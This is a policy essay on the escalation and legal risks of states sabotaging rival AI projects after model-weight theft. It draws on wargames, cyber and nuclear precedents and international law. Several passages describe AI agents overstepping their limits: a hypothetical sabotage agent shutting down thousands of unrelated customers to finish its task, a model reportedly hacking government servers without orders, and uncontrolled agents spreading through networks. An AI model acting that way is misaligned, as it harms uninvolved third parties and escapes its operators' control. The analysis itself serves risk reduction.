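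The thief can make a similar calculation. If it expects to lose its data centers within weeks, it may immediately use the stolen model for things it couldn't do later, such as a large hacking campaign it had been holding in reserve. It might also sabotage the victim's project first.

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A leader with the only AGI might therefore be more willing to use force than the anxious follower in most accounts of MAIM, and theft is one of the quickest ways to lose such a monopoly. The leader would be most tempted to use force between the theft and the day the thief had enough chips to use the model on a large scale, because after that the leader would have less left to protect.

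Delay may not make either side safer. In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other. If she is right, sabotage that holds back both sides by a year would add a year of ambiguity, during which either might attack by mistake. The argument is weaker if people use the extra year to negotiate or to make AI safer, which is the main reason to want a delay.

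### Taiwan and third states

Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait turns into war. Taiwan matters to AI developers because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. If the United States attacked China's data centers and deprived Chinese developers of the chips inside, China could respond by blockading the island to deprive American developers of new ones.

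China's response to sabotage could bring in armed forces within days. For example, Chinese ships could stop traffic to Taiwan and call it an inspection. The United States might then send more ships and aircraft, and China might hack American ports to slow them down. The American president would have to decide whether China was still responding to the sabotage or had begun an invasion. By then, the dispute over model weights may no longer matter much to either side.

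A crisis could also come before the sabotage. A government that hesitates to sabotage a rival's AI in peacetime may feel freer to do so once a crisis over Taiwan has started. The target would then be much more likely to see the attack as part of a war.

Other countries may join in because they gain when the two leaders damage each other. Russia, for instance, could sabotage an American project when Washington already expected an attack from China, so that China would be blamed. Russian military hackers attempted a similar deception when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware disguised to look North Korean. Investigators identified the deception, but a government already exchanging cyberattacks with a rival might retaliate before investigators finished their work.

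Russia also matters as a nuclear power. CNAS describes a shift from a nuclear order with two main powers to a more volatile one with three. If the United States raised its nuclear alert to deter China, Russian officers would have to consider whether the alert was really about China, and might raise their own. Sabotage could also draw allies into the conflict, because American companies have data centers in many countries. China might see one in Japan as a legitimate target, but Japan would see sabotage there as an attack on its own territory.

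### AI agents that spread beyond their target

Cyberattacks have spread further than the attackers intended. In 2017 Russian military hackers planted destructive software, later called NotPetya, in a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Stuxnet also spread beyond its target in Iran. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 40% of them in other countries. They came to little harm because Stuxnet damaged equipment only when it found the particular arrangement of machines it was built to attack.

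An attack run by AI agents would be harder to confine in this way. Stuxnet's developers fixed its behavior in advance, whereas agents choose each step according to what they find. Hackers already use them. Anthropic reported that in September 2025 a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. An agent ordered to stop a training run instead might go through a cloud company's control system and shut down thousands of other customers because that was the quickest way to finish its task.

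The attacking government could then truthfully deny that it had meant to hit them, but few people would believe it. A government could also mistake an accident for an attack, since models now break into systems without orders from any government. Cory Alpert's *US v China* (The Straits Times, 2026) recounts that on the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. If the servers had belonged to China instead of an American ally, Beijing would have had to decide whether to accept that an American company had lost control of its product.

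### What exercises have found

No state is known to have sabotaged a frontier AI project, so much of the evidence comes from exercises. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is the closest to the problem of a runaway or misattributed attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with different participants. Each run lasted two hours and was designed for ten to 16 people. They played senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor, and had to agree on advice for the President.

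In the first turn, a massive cyberattack had struck and the government could not tell who was responsible. In the second, set about a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through the world's networks for unknown reasons.

The participants' preferred response depended mostly on whom they blamed. They favored "very different and mutually incompatible responses" to China, terrorists and a rogue AI agent. They therefore wanted much faster ways to identify an attacker, and many thought the government would need help from AI companies to get them. They also asked for backup communications, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis. Many doubted that the United States could respond effectively if the agents had spread as widely as the scenario described.

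This suggests that blaming the wrong attacker would lead to the wrong kind of response, perhaps one that makes things worse. A government that believes China attacked it will prepare to retaliate, when it might need China's help to shut down the agents. The same difficulty arises with more ordinary attackers in another set of exercises. In a CSIS scenario republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), a cyberattack on the American power grid leaves millions without heat in winter. Private security companies publicly blame Russia before the intelligence agencies can reach a judgment, and rumors online blame oil companies or environmental activists. A president could face pressure to retaliate well before knowing who was responsible.

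Red Kraken, the CSIS exercise, simulated a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS ran it once, on July 21, 2026. Members of two House committees played the United States, and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. The scenario opened in summer 2027, when Chinese forces had effectively quarantined the island and American intelligence saw signs of coming cyberattacks on transportation.

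Each side distributed a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were traditional targets, such as ports and railways, and five were newer weaknesses, such as the AI software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it placed at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

The American players first spread their defenses widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days. When the players then protected the main transportation hubs, it attacked the ports again, along with commercial logistics software and IT services. In the last move it targeted undefended AI logistics systems to corrupt the information that people would use to decide what to ship and where. Its aim was to gain time for China. The worry for escalation is that American leaders would have to guess whether a three-day stoppage at a port was a signal,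 preparation for an invasion or the beginning of one.

Red Kraken doesn't show how the United States would have retaliated, because the American team only assigned defenses. CSIS wants future games to include the risk of escalation. The agent also learned from operations that somebody had discovered and documented, which may differ from the ones that worked best.

Two other sets of games suggest that confidence can be as dangerous as fear. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, participants learned that China was racing to AGI, and those who believed the first to reach it would gain a lasting advantage tended to give more aggressive advice. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* used a much larger wargame, with 580 players, to study cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. In two crises between similar nuclear powers, players did not rush to use nuclear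 weapons when they feared that hackers had compromised their own systems. Those who believed they could hack the enemy's systems were more inclined to plan aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. A country with the world's best AI might well believe it could hack its enemy's systems. That belief would be dangerous after a theft, because the thief could have used the stolen model to find and fix the weaknesses in those systems.

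Games like these can reveal a misunderstanding or a missing plan that nobody had thought of, but they can't provide a probability of war. Four independent runs without a war would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a 53% chance of war in each run. Nobody dies if the players make a mistake, and organizers decide which options the players see. All the participants in Robot Insurgency advised an American president, so the exercise couldn't test how Chinese leaders would have interpreted the advice.

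### How often cyberattacks have led to force

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that they rarely led to escalation. Iran's reaction to Stuxnet is typical. Iranian hackers later disrupted the websites of American banks and wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, probably partly in revenge, but Iran did not respond with missiles.

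Governments have sometimes used cyberattacks to avoid using force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off airstrikes and the United States hacked Iranian military systems instead. Erica and Shawn Lonergan argue in a 2023 book on cyber conflict that hacking is poorly suited to escalation, because a government may not have access to the right system when it wants to retaliate and the effects are often modest and temporary. In survey experiments by Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to use force in response to a cyberattack than in response to a physical attack that did the same damage.

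The known exceptions involved enemies who were already fighting. In 2015 an American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a hacker for the Islamic State. In May 2019, during several days of rocket fire from Gaza, Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas hackers were using.

This is good evidence that quietly interfering with a training run probably won't start a war, but it is much weaker evidence about an attack that disables most of a great power's AI compute. Nearly all past operations were espionage, nuisance or repairable damage, and governments may have shown restraint because the effects were too small to risk a war over. Sabotage that delayed a rival's AI by six months would have almost no precedent, and the victim might believe its survival was at stake.

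### Strikes on nuclear programs

The closest precedents for physical attacks are strikes on nuclear programs. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor supplied by France. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not strike back. It never rebuilt the reactor. Experts still disagree about how useful the reactor would have been for making a bomb, and so about how much time Israel gained.

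The effect on Iraq's resolve is clearer. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had been drifting toward a weapons option before the strike and set up a secret, better-funded weapons program after it. By a commonly cited estimate, the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Iraq also switched to enriching uranium, which it could do in places that were harder to find. Iraq may have been within a few years of a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program.

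Syria reacted differently. Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor in the Syrian desert in September 2007 and said nothing about the strike in public for more than ten years. Syria insisted that the building had not been a reactor, cleared the site and didn't retaliate. It is not known to have tried to build another reactor. Israel's silence seems to have helped, because it let President Assad avoid retaliating without admitting that he had lost a reactor or had been building one. Syria also had little capacity to start over, since it had relied on North Korean help and fell into civil war in 2011.

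The attacks on Iran are the most relevant, because Iran had many sites and its own experts. Israel began bombing in June 2025, and the United States joined on June 22 with strikes on three nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon soon estimated up to two years. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, and some at an American base in Qatar after warning that they were coming. It then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

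Within nine months the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again, and this time Iran's retaliation reached data centers in the Gulf. The attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate an end to its nuclear program had still not succeeded by November 2026, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

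Like a stolen model, the uranium can be moved before an attack. Bombers can wreck a large plant, but its most valuable product fits into portable containers. Model weights are even easier to move, though attackers would have better prospects against chips. Even so, Iraq's case suggests that the target may respond to an attack by committing to a program it had been undecided about. Many observers doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but a strike on its data centers could convince its leaders that they should be.

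Unlike these targets, China has nuclear weapons, and it could retaliate against the American mainland whether a strike failed or succeeded. Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack. Ukrainian drones hit Russian nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025 without a nuclear response, and India and Pakistan fought for several days the month before. Perry World House notes that the conflict between India and Pakistan quickly grew to include Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Both countries soon accepted a ceasefire, but neither had been trying to take away something the other considered decisive for its future. An attacker that wanted to halt a Chinese AI project would have to keep bombing until the delay was long enough, and each further strike would give China more reason to think the attacker would not stop at data centers.

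### Limiting escalation

An attacker can make war less likely by choosing sabotage whose effects are temporary and stay within the AI project. Cutting a site's power for two days leaves the target with something to lose if it retaliates. But such attacks gain little time, so a theft victim that wants months of delay will be tempted to use more dangerous ones. States could at least avoid attacking data centers and networks that carry nuclear orders or warnings, and could publicly promise not to attack them. They could also require a person's approval before an AI agent enters each new network, even though this would slow the attack.

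The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would also help, and it requires no agreement with the other side.

A government that had just disabled a training site might also limit escalation by telling the target that it was responsible, that the attack was over and that no military operation would follow. This only works for overt sabotage, because a state that wants its attack to pass for an accident can't admit to it. A state that had nothing to do with an outage would also have trouble proving its innocence. If an escaped AI agent caused the outage, that state might have to share the agent's logs, and possibly details of the model, with the country it suspects of stealing its models.

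The channel on AI that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in May 2026 could carry such messages. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was again on the agenda when Xi came to the White House in September. Alpert called the visit an opportunity to set up meaningful guard rails. Perry World House sees more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. Xi and President Biden set a small precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

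Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Washington can't get Beijing to engage on nuclear arms control or missile defense, but that Chinese officials seem more interested in talking about AI. He thinks they see a gap in capability that may favor the United States. If that is why they are interested, a successful theft would weaken their motive to talk by closing the gap.

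A theft would also strain the channel politically, and precedents suggest it might not stay open in the short run. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets by hacking, and China suspended the two countries' working group on cyber issues. China cut off several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore them only in November 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

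The 2014 dispute ended better. In September 2015, as the United States prepared sanctions, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and they set up a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime. Chinese hacking of American companies fell for a time, though American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. So a theft might eventually lead to better rules. But the agreement came sixteen months after the indictments, and a victim deciding whether to disable a rival's data center would have days.

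A channel that does routine technical work is more likely to stay open than one that depends on leaders wanting to talk. The United States and Russia have exchanged missile notifications through dedicated centers since the 1980s, and in 2013 they added cyber incidents. In October 2016, after Russian hackers had stolen emails from the Democratic Party, the Obama administration used this channel to warn Moscow against interfering with the election. Both sides were still staffing the centers even though relations were very poor. The United States and China could have duty officers exchange similar notifications about AI incidents, and agree to continue even if one side accused the other of theft. They would have to agree to this before a theft, because neither leader could easily propose it in the week after one.

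## Whether sabotage is a lawful answer to theft

If a state steals model weights by hacking from abroad, it might not be breaking international law, but bombing a data center in response almost certainly would. Governments disagree about the legality of many acts between these two. The rules come from treaties, especially the UN Charter, and from custom, which is what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. For cyber operations, lawyers also consult the Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding guide by experts working with the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia.

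### Whether the theft breaks the law

The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers treat as the standard statement of the rules on state responsibility, define a wrongful act as one that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its obligations. Hacking is attributable to a state if it is done by the state's army or intelligence service, or by a private group following the state's instructions.

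Showing that the theft breached international law is harder. No treaty bans espionage, and the Tallinn Manual's experts concluded that cyber spying in peacetime isn't unlawful in itself, though the method used may be. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* quotes the Pentagon's general counsel, who took much the same view in 2020.

Customary international law gives trade secrets no special protection either. In CCDCOE's hypothetical *Scenario 09*, a military unit working from its own country hacks several foreign technology companies and takes hundreds of terabytes of data. A diplomat and an employee of one company help from inside the victim state. The analysis finds no breach in the remote hacking alone, but it finds that the diplomat broke diplomatic law and that both helpers may have violated the victim state's sovereignty. An engineer who copies weights onto a drive for a foreign government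 may therefore give the victim state a better legal case than a hacker who takes the same file from overseas.

Not every government would accept that analysis. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) applies the dispute over when a cyber operation violates sovereignty to model weights. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access to computers in another state violates its sovereignty. Most Western states look for physical damage, lost functionality or interference with government functions, and copying a file may cause none of these. Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty is a separate rule of law that a cyber operation can break, and the United States has avoided a clear answer.

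| View of sovereignty | Copying weights from abroad | Disabling the server that holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized access violates it (France, the African Union) | Unlawful | Unlawful, unless the theft justifies it |
| Only harmful effects violate it (Canada, Germany, the Netherlands) | Usually lawful | Usually unlawful, and the theft doesn't justify it |
| It is not a separate rule (Britain) | Lawful unless it amounts to force or coercion | Lawful unless it amounts to force or coercion |

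Canada, Germany and the Netherlands would be in the most awkward position as victims, because in their view the theft would probably be lawful but disabling the server probably would not.

The theft would be unlawful under China's stated view. In a 2021 paper on sovereignty in cyberspace, China wrote that no state should enter another's networks without permission or engage in "theft of important data". If China stole American weights, Washington could quote this back to Beijing. But if Washington adopted the rule itself, much of the National Security Agency's work abroad would become unlawful too.

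The law may be moving toward the stricter view. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues that the African Union's statement makes it very hard to maintain that harmless cyber spying is lawful. Kurosaki agrees about where the law is heading, but notes that states don't make customary law by majority vote. The states most affected do spy, and their practice matters a great deal.

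### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful step that a state may take in response to another state's violation of international law. If the theft didn't violate international law, the victim has no right to take countermeasures. Kurosaki thinks this leaves the United States without a clear legal basis for countermeasures after weight theft.

Quiet sabotage might not need that basis. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered cyber operations against China's AI training data. They found no rule against cyber sabotage as such and thought that carefully designed operations could avoid breaking any other rule. China could use the same argument to justify sabotaging an American training run.

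Corn and Jensen see the rule against coercion as the main legal danger for sabotage that falls short of force. A state must not coerce another over matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself, and AI policy is plausibly one of them. Sabotage is easier to call coercion if it is meant to make a government abandon its AI project, as a threat under MAIM is, than if it merely wastes the government's time.

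If the theft was unlawful, the victim may take countermeasures, but only to make the thief stop the wrong and repair the harm. The International Law Commission's 2001 commentary describes countermeasures as "a form of inducement, not punishment". Regaining a lead or deterring other thieves may be a strategic reason for sabotage, but neither justifies it as a countermeasure.

The response must also be proportionate, though it needn't match the wrong exactly. In the 1970s, France refused to let an American airline change to a smaller plane in London on flights from the West Coast. The United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and arbitrators accepted this as proportionate. But the International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately when it diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. By analogy, cutting a training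 site's power for two days might be a proportionate answer to the loss of a frontier model. Destroying chips that the thief would need years to replace probably wouldn't be, and it would also conflict with the requirement that countermeasures be reversible as far as possible.

Before acting, the victim must call on the thief to meet its obligations. Normally it must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it has to act urgently to preserve its rights. Britain said in 2018 that it did not accept a duty to give notice in every case. Covert sabotage is hard to reconcile with these rules because the thief isn't supposed to know about it.

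A victim that sabotages the wrong country's project in response is responsible for an unlawful act, even if the mistake was honest. The CCDCOE notes that international courts tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence". A government that is only 80% sure of the culprit might meet that standard.

The victim has two other legal routes. It can take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats or imposing an embargo that no treaty forbids, without showing that the theft was wrongful. It can also plead necessity, which doesn't depend on a prior wrong either. Its action must then be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Disabling a server hours before hackers use the stolen model against a power grid might qualify, but slowing down the rival's work on next year's model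 wouldn't. The plea also fails if the victim contributed to the danger, and the accused state would surely argue that the developer's poor security did so.

### What the victim could demand

If copying the weights was unlawful, the wrong was probably complete when the transfer ended. Under the International Law Commission's articles, lasting effects don't by themselves turn a completed act into a continuing one. The victim can still demand reparation and take countermeasures to get it. The thief would have to restore the earlier situation if possible, which would require deleting every copy of the weights, and pay for any remaining loss, including proven loss of profits.

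Timor-Leste once made a similar demand of Australia, a much larger state. In December 2013, Australian agents seized documents and data from the Canberra office of a lawyer who worked for Timor-Leste. Timor-Leste asked the International Court of Justice to order Australia to list every copy within five days and destroy them all "beyond recovery". The court instead told Australia to keep the material and any copies under seal and to ensure that nobody used the contents against Timor-Leste, according to its *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2015). Australia returned everything in May 2015, and Timor-Leste dropped the case before the judges ruled on whether the seizure was lawful.

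The case helps a victim of weight theft, because the court treated copies as seriously as originals. But Australia admitted having the material and was willing to appear before the court. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, and a state that denies the theft can't list its copies without admitting it. Countermeasures must end once the thief has complied. If it claims to have deleted everything, the victim must either believe it or continue an attack that may no longer be lawful.

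### Force and self-defense

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. The main exceptions are action authorized by the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, and self-defense against an armed attack. Australia says in a statement collected in CCDCOE's *Use of force* that a cyberattack counts as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional military operation. France does not rule out that a cyberattack without physical effects could also count.

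Many scholars think Stuxnet was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen noted in 2024 that no state had said so.

Stealing a model's weights is not an armed attack, however valuable the model, so the victim can't claim self-defense. An armed attack is usually considered more serious than other uses of force. The International Court of Justice drew that distinction in 1986, though the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense. Copying weights destroys nothing, so it meets neither threshold.

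The victim state might instead claim to be defending itself against what the thief will do next. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Under that test, as quoted by The Statesman, the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers now prefer a looser test, under which a state may act in its last window of opportunity even if the attack is not about to happen. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* explains that these lawyers developed the looser test for terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, where waiting could be catastrophic.

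Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counts at most four states that have explicitly called the test lawful and 120 that have rejected it. Many of the 120 spoke together through the Non-Aligned Movement, so the figure overstates how many examined the question on their own. Even so, such limited support is a very poor basis for claiming that customary international law has changed.

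### When a data center is a military target

Once two states are at war, a separate body of law governs what they may attack, and it applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. After Iran's drones hit Amazon's facilities in the Gulf, Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explained how these rules apply. A data center is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A site that processes intelligence or runs military AI easily meets the first condition, but one that only trained a military model in the past does not, unless the armed forces still use it or plan to.

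The prevailing view is that an attacker who is unsure whether a site is civilian must presume that it is. Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to identify the centers' role in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before striking.

Many data centers serve soldiers and civilians at once. A lawyer interviewed by The Intercept (2026) said that, on the dominant view, one military use can make the whole building a target. States disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside counts when judging whether an attack is excessive. The United States and Israel don't count it, while the International Committee of the Red Cross does. On the American view, a military agency that ran a stolen model on a few racks in a commercial data center could expose every other customer's equipment to attack in wartime.

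In peacetime, these rules don't give the victim permission to strike. It would first need a lawful reason to use force at all.

### Three responses to a theft

Wiping a server that holds the stolen copy comes closest to what the law allows. If the theft was unlawful, deletion would do part of what the thief ought to do anyway. A strict lawyer could object that a countermeasure should press the thief to delete the copy, whereas wiping the server does it for the thief and can't be reversed. The legal case is also weaker if the server holds other people's records, or a version the thief has improved with its own work. If the thief rents the server in a third country, the theft doesn't excuse a breach of that country's rights. Australia's wiping of criminals' servers is a limited precedent because it didn't target another government's intelligence service.

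Cutting power to a training site is riskier. A two-day outage confined to the site is probably below force, though many states would call it a violation of sovereignty. The victim of the theft could defend the outage as a reversible countermeasure if the theft was unlawful and the victim had first demanded that the thief delete the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues list nearby power plants among the possible targets, and disabling one could black out homes and hospitals. If people died, the outage could count as force and perhaps as an armed attack, which would give the thief a right to self-defense. When China would claim that right is hard to predict. In CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, Beijing urges prudence in applying the law on the use of force to cyberspace.

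Bombing the site would be a use of force by any definition, so it can't be a countermeasure, and necessity can't excuse it. Without Security Council approval, it would be lawful only as self-defense against an armed attack that had happened or was imminent, so the victim would need evidence of far more than the theft.

### Whether a bid for dominance is an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that critics who call threats of sabotage coercive mistake self-defense for aggression. The UN Charter does not define "act of war", so their legal claim has to be that such a project is an armed attack or an imminent one.

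The best argument that sabotage is lawful borrows from the case for striking nuclear programs. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law defended Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran, arguing that Israel could hardly have stopped a nuclear attack once Iran had the weapon. A superintelligence that could disable a rival's nuclear forces would make this problem worse. If a state had threatened to subdue its rivals and was weeks from an intelligence recursion, a right to self-defense that began only after the first attack would come too late to protect them.

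But this argument needs a hostile intention as well as a dangerous capability. The center could cite Iranian vows to destroy Israel as evidence of intention, but an AI laboratory that hopes to cure diseases and make money may be building the same system as one that hopes to rule the world. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state may arm itself as heavily as it likes, except where it has accepted limits. Corn and Jensen think China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to qualify as an imminent armed attack on the United States. The claim would also endanger whichever country was ahead. If a bid for dominance were an armed attack, China might have a better case for striking American data centers than the United States would have for striking Chinese ones.

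The claim is therefore wrong as a statement of present law. The Charter also bans threats of force, so a state that publicly promised to bomb a rival's data center would generally break the law by making the promise. A threat of sabotage below the level of force would not violate this ban.

Norms may adapt, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but if 120 states won't accept a strike on a nuclear program even at the last chance to stop it, they will probably be slower to accept one on an AI project. A treaty would change the rules more quickly. Scher and colleagues propose one in which states agree in advance to "Protective Actions" against any party that pursues superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. Consent can make an otherwise unlawful act lawful between the states that consent. But lawyers would probably dispute whether a state can consent years ahead to being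 bombed, and the treaty couldn't bind a thief that had refused to sign.

### How far the law has restrained states

Legal objections have not stopped powerful states from using force when they badly wanted to. When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the threat imminent because Israel was about to strike and Iran would then attack American bases, according to Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*. By that reasoning, an ally's planned attack can create the imminent threat. After the American raid that captured Venezuela's president in January, the political scientist Annette Idler told the International Bar Association that the United States appeared willing to "use force first and manage legality later".

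During that raid, parts of Caracas lost power. SecurityWeek relayed a *New York Times* report that a cyberattack caused the blackout and that some neighborhoods near the military base had no power for up to 36 hours. CyberScoop found the public evidence more complicated and doubted that the attack was purely digital. Most governments don't disclose such operations, as RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* points out. This secrecy also keeps the law vague, because states that hide their operations don't explain why they considered them lawful.

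The law has more influence on the kind of operation a government chooses. The Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that his office applied its reading of the rules when reviewing military cyber operations. If lawyers can approve a brief, contained outage but not a missile strike, officials have one more reason to prefer the outage, though they would probably prefer it anyway for fear of war.

It also affects how much help a victim can expect. Allies can each impose sanctions under their own laws without agreeing that the theft was unlawful, but Kurosaki argues that any stronger collective response would require that agreement. States also disagree about whether an ally may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Estonia has said it may, and France has rejected the idea. An American government that wanted allies to help disable a Chinese server would have to persuade them that copying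 data from abroad is unlawful, even though several of them do it themselves.
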